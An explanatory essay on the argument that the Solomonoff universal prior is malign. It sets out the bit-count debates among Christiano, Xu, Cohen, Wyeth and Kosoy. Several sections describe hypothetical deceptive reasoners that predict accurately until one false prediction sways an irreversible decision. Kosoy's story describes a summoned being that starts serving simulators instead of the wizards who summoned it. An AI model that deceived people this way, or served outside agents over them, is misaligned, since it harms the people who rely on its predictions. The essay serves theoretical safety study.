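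The agents also have to pick out our data from everything they could print, but they care only about data on which an important decision depends. Suppose they choose targets according to the same prior as ours, restricted to such data. If these data make up 2^(−B) of the prior, the restriction multiplies the weight of each by 2^B, so our data take D − B bits instead of D. But the program also has to specify a world with agents and a place to read its output, which takes S bits. The agents in many such worlds may never try to influence anyone, which adds W bits.

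| | Direct program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated world and output channel | 0 | S |
| Agents decide to try | 0 | W |
| Picking out our data | D | D − B |
| Total | D | D + S + W − B |

The agents' program has more weight if B is larger than S + W. (A deterministic program prints only one sequence, so W and D − B are averages over many simulated worlds and many ways of reading them.)

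Xu suggests figures for several of these quantities, but only the first has much behind it:

| Quantity | Xu's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of the Game of Life | about 4 bytes | estimate from the shortest of several programs, which have 6 to 96 bytes |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | guess that some 8-by-8 pattern leads to intelligent life |
| Output channel | at most 2 bytes | guess |
| Universes whose reference machine suits the agents | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | guess |
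| Decisions important enough to target | 1 in 1,000 | guess |

Xu rounds the first three rows up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. He uses the shortest program because agents can concentrate on reference machines that suit them. On a machine chosen for other reasons, S could be hundreds of bits larger.

In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a later exchange with the researcher Michael Cohen, Christiano points out that a 1% probability that a civilisation tries adds only 7 bits. With S at 128 and W at 7, the agents need B to exceed 135. The last two rows of the table give them only 30 to 40 bits, so on those figures the direct program wins easily.

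But those rows leave out the places where nobody uses a universal prior. If our world had 2^326 equally simple addresses and only a billion belonged to decisions made with such a prior, B would rise by another 296 bits and the agents would win by at least 190 bits. However, M does not weight all addresses equally, and the result depends mostly on how it weights them, which nobody knows.

Xu also guesses that the data would contain at least a million bytes of information about the people's situation. He infers that every surviving program must be at least that long, leaving plenty of room for a 16-byte world. The inference doesn't follow, because a short program can print output far longer than itself, as a program for the digits of π does. Xu admits to some circularity here.

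### One false prediction

Xu argues that a change in behaviour requires extra code only if a programmer writes the change into the program. "Green until t, then blue" loses to "always green" because it needs that extra code. In programs that contain reasoning agents, the agents decide to be accurate until inaccuracy benefits them. Their decision follows from the laws of their world, so the program needs neither a date nor a revision clause.

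M's regret relative to the direct program is still at most D bits, so the agents cannot mislead M indefinitely. But a single error may use up very little of that. Suppose the direct program and one program with agents have predicted equally well so far and hold nearly all the weight. The agents' program now gives a false symbol probability 1, while the direct program gives the true one probability 1:

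| Odds of the agents' program to the direct one | M's probability for the false symbol | M's log loss when the true symbol arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 bits |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 8 to 1 | 89% | 3.2 bits |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 10 bits |
| 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% | 19.9 bits |

When the agents' program predicts wrongly, the true symbol eliminates it, but people may already have acted on the prediction. If D is 1,000 and the direct program predicts every symbol perfectly, the bound allows at most 100 errors of 10 bits each. That is very few over a billion predictions, but the bound gives little protection to someone who needs M for one irreversible decision, because the agents can wait until then to make an error.

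A false prediction adds no loss to a program if the observed data never show that it was wrong. This includes predictions about the results of actions that nobody takes. This is also how a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI from opening a door, since AIXI never tests the prediction that deters it.

Giving M more data before relying on it helps. Each deterministic program's output is fixed, so as the data continue without a departure, the combined weight of all the programs that will ever depart from them can only fall relative to the direct program's, and it tends to zero. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) adds that the moments when agents would intervene have short descriptions and so become rare, as round-numbered dates do. However, no general method can calculate how much data is enough, and Wyeth thinks the threat of intervention could influence people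 for many years, particularly around important decisions.

### Better priors inside hypotheses

Christiano also makes a broader argument that doesn't need simulated universes. A universal prior can contain a good method of predicting the data either as a program that implements the method or as a program for a reasoner who finds it.

Xu illustrates the indirect route with an imaginary version of the Python programming language in which programmers must type every letter and digit of code ten times. A program of 1,000 letters and digits would need 10,000 characters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs any text in quotation marks, and quoted text needs no repetition. Typing each letter of exec ten times and then quoting the ordinary program takes only 1,044 characters. The shortest version of almost every long program therefore uses exec, and any safeguards the designer built into the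 awkward language no longer apply.

A reasoner can play the same role as exec. Suppose the best direct hypothesis takes 1,000 bits under the outer prior. Suppose also that a reasoner takes 300 bits to specify and has thought about which hypotheses are plausible, and that the same hypothesis takes 600 bits under the reasoner's own prior. The route through the reasoner then takes 900 bits, so it has 2^100 times the weight of the direct hypothesis. Christiano's example of such thinking is "I think, therefore I am". An agent can ignore every hypothesis that fails to explain why the agent exists, or under which its choices make no difference, and this excludes most programs.

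The reasoner described so far improves the predictions, but its motive for making them can make it dangerous. An agent with almost any aim has a reason to predict well for as long as accuracy brings it influence, so the data cannot distinguish an agent that wants to be accurate from one that is waiting for an opportunity to pursue a different aim. The prior gives more weight to whichever of the two has the shorter description. Even a reasoner with no hidden aim may do badly on questions unlike those in the data.

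Christiano prefers to fix the problem by improving the outer prior. If that prior already reflected everything a reasoner could work out in advance, going through the reasoner would save nothing. He is unsure how serious the problem is in practice, but considers it a large obstacle for theory.

### What the agents could know

Cohen objects that agents inside a program cannot find out which parts of their world the program prints. In the exchange in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he considers a machine that simulates the agents' world on its scratch tapes and writes to its output tape but never reads from it, so nothing in the agents' world depends on the output. A machine with ten internal states might have 80 output instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. There are then 3^80 possibilities, or 127 bits of uncertainty, which the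 agents cannot reduce without evidence, however intelligent they are. Cohen adds that sensible agents would not use resources on a wild guess. One can assume at each step that they do so with some small probability, but each assumption adds more bits.

Christiano replies that the direct program has the same difficulty, because the people who built the camera also knew nothing about the machine, and hardly any output rules happen to print a camera's data. The agents can at least try to target many rules by repeating their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in particles of unprecedented energy and in a quadrillion cameras, and they can ignore all the rules they can't affect. He is confident that they can control a far larger share of the output rules than print the camera's data. He grants that the camera has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when there are fewer other things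 to print.

This reply puts Cohen's 127 bits on both sides of the comparison. The comparison depends on the ratio between the two shares, which neither Cohen nor the reply calculates.

Timing raises a similar problem. The simplest output rules start printing at the first step, long before any agents exist, and this early output would rule out the programs that use them. Xu answers that a program can start reading at a step number that is enormous but has a short description, such as 10^(10^10). Agents who understood this could wait for such a step.

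*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a further objection: M is incomputable, so agents inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. A reply in the same discussion is that the agents may need only a much more efficient method that gives similar answers, and that methods for solving the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. Humans can prove theorems about M without computing it, so agents could also know its general tendencies. Predicting what M will output for a particular person is harder. If that person's actions depend on M's exact output, there may be no program that outputs their later data, in which case the direct program will eventually fail too.

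### Charging for the agents' time

The agents' program must run a whole history before it prints anything useful, so a speed prior would reduce its weight. The reduction may be modest, because the penalty is logarithmic in the number of steps. If the program takes 10^30 times as many steps as the direct one, S_Kt adds about 100 bits to its total. The direct program then overtakes it only if the agents' program was ahead by less than that.

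A faster program would probably beat both, since the direct program also has to simulate a universe. A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes a mixture of all programs up to a given length that finish within a fixed number of steps. This mixture is computable, and the usual regret bound holds for each efficient predictor. Another commenter responds that the time limit excludes any full simulation of our universe. The mixture would instead rely on predictors that take shortcuts, and one of them might be a reasoner with its own aims, which could still choose when to make a false prediction without violating the regret bound.

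Xu reports a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast program may solve a task by searching for a neural network and then running it. Finding a fast network may take longer than finding a slow one, so the fastest program overall can contain a network that runs longer than necessary and could use the extra time for planning.

The agents also have to consider time, because computing power they use to influence other worlds is not available for anything else. Xu accepts that they might decide the effort isn't worthwhile, but notes that one large investigation could serve many targets.

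### Whether the direct program is shorter after all

Wyeth calls the world that uses M "Predictoria" and the world whose inhabitants want to influence it "Adversaria". His essay quotes an argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai in which the two worlds have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. The laws then take the same number of bits in both programs, so any difference in length comes from the starting conditions and the address of the data. That address is the real camera in Predictoria's program and one of a trillion simulations run by Adversaria in the other.

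Addresses have a limited total weight, so running more simulations gives Adversaria more weight only if it increases the share of simple addresses that lead to our data. Naming one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion. This counts against Dai's suggestion that each simulation has about as much weight as the real Predictoria, so that together they outweigh it. Wyeth also denies that a trillion simulations give Adversaria a trillion times the weight.

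Wyeth does think Adversaria has one real advantage. M has no built-in assumption that its data come from an observer rather than, say, the inside of a star. The direct program has to use bits to point to a sensor on an inhabited planet, while the agents consider only decision-makers from the start. He previously thought that if M gave weight to simulations, we should too, so there would be no attack to worry about. He changed his mind because we already know that whatever makes our predictions is part of our world, and M gives weight to simulations partly because they explain that fact.

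A program could apply the same restriction without any agents. It would generate worlds according to the prior, keep only data on which someone bases an important decision, and predict honestly from those data. If describing the restriction took 120 bits, and describing the agents' world and their decision to try took 135, this program would have about 33,000 times the agents' weight. Cohen suspects that describing the restriction directly takes fewer bits than describing a world where a civilisation invents it. Christiano suspects the opposite, because a program that describes the prior it belongs to may be longer than one that describes a simple universe with life in it.

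Groups of agents with different aims might also push the same prediction in opposite directions and achieve nothing. Xu replies that the group with the simplest world may dominate, since a program ten bits shorter has about a thousand times the weight. A hundred equally simple groups could take turns, each acting with a probability of 1%.

According to Wyeth, Adversaria needs a short program, life that evolves fairly early, inhabitants who care a great deal about other universes, and enough computing power to simulate them. It may also need to coordinate with similar worlds. He finds no outright error in the argument, but guesses that M is probably not malign in practice.

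### Systems that people can build

Since nobody can run M, the argument matters in practice only if it also applies to computable systems. Christiano thinks it does, and that neural networks have an implicit prior with the same weakness. David Matolcsi (2024) contends in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general one can replace it.

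The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives her own version in a review of Xu's essay. She imagines wizards summoning a very intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It can't simulate other universes, but it can estimate what kinds of civilisation arise in simple ones and what they would choose to simulate. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation focused on its own point of view, and starts serving the simulators instead of the wizards.

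In Kosoy's version, the predictor itself reasons about distant agents and no program has to run their world, so a penalty on running time would not remove them. The problem arises whenever a predictor prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Such hypotheses need extra rules to connect the laws of physics to the predictor's sensors, and simulators can make those rules short. Kosoy therefore thinks a robust defence has to change what hypotheses refer to.

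A commenter on the same essay doubts that anyone should act on such a conclusion. People rarely let an abstract argument about the universe override their concern for those in front of them, partly because they distrust such arguments. A designer could make a system similarly cautious by having it stop and consult a person whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answers that a system that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything. She adds that a system that instead ignored hypotheses below some probability threshold might ignore the true one, which she expects to be astronomically less probable than the simulation hypothesis.

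Current evidence from neural networks shows nothing so extreme. The networks that Finzi and colleagues trained could not even learn to apply rule 30 for 48 steps, so finding and running a universe that contains a civilisation is far beyond them. A trained network could more plausibly contain a reasoner of the kind Christiano's broader argument describes. But a system that can find and run a reasoner much cleverer than the rest of itself is using its computing power badly, and its designers would have good reason to build that reasoning in explicitly.
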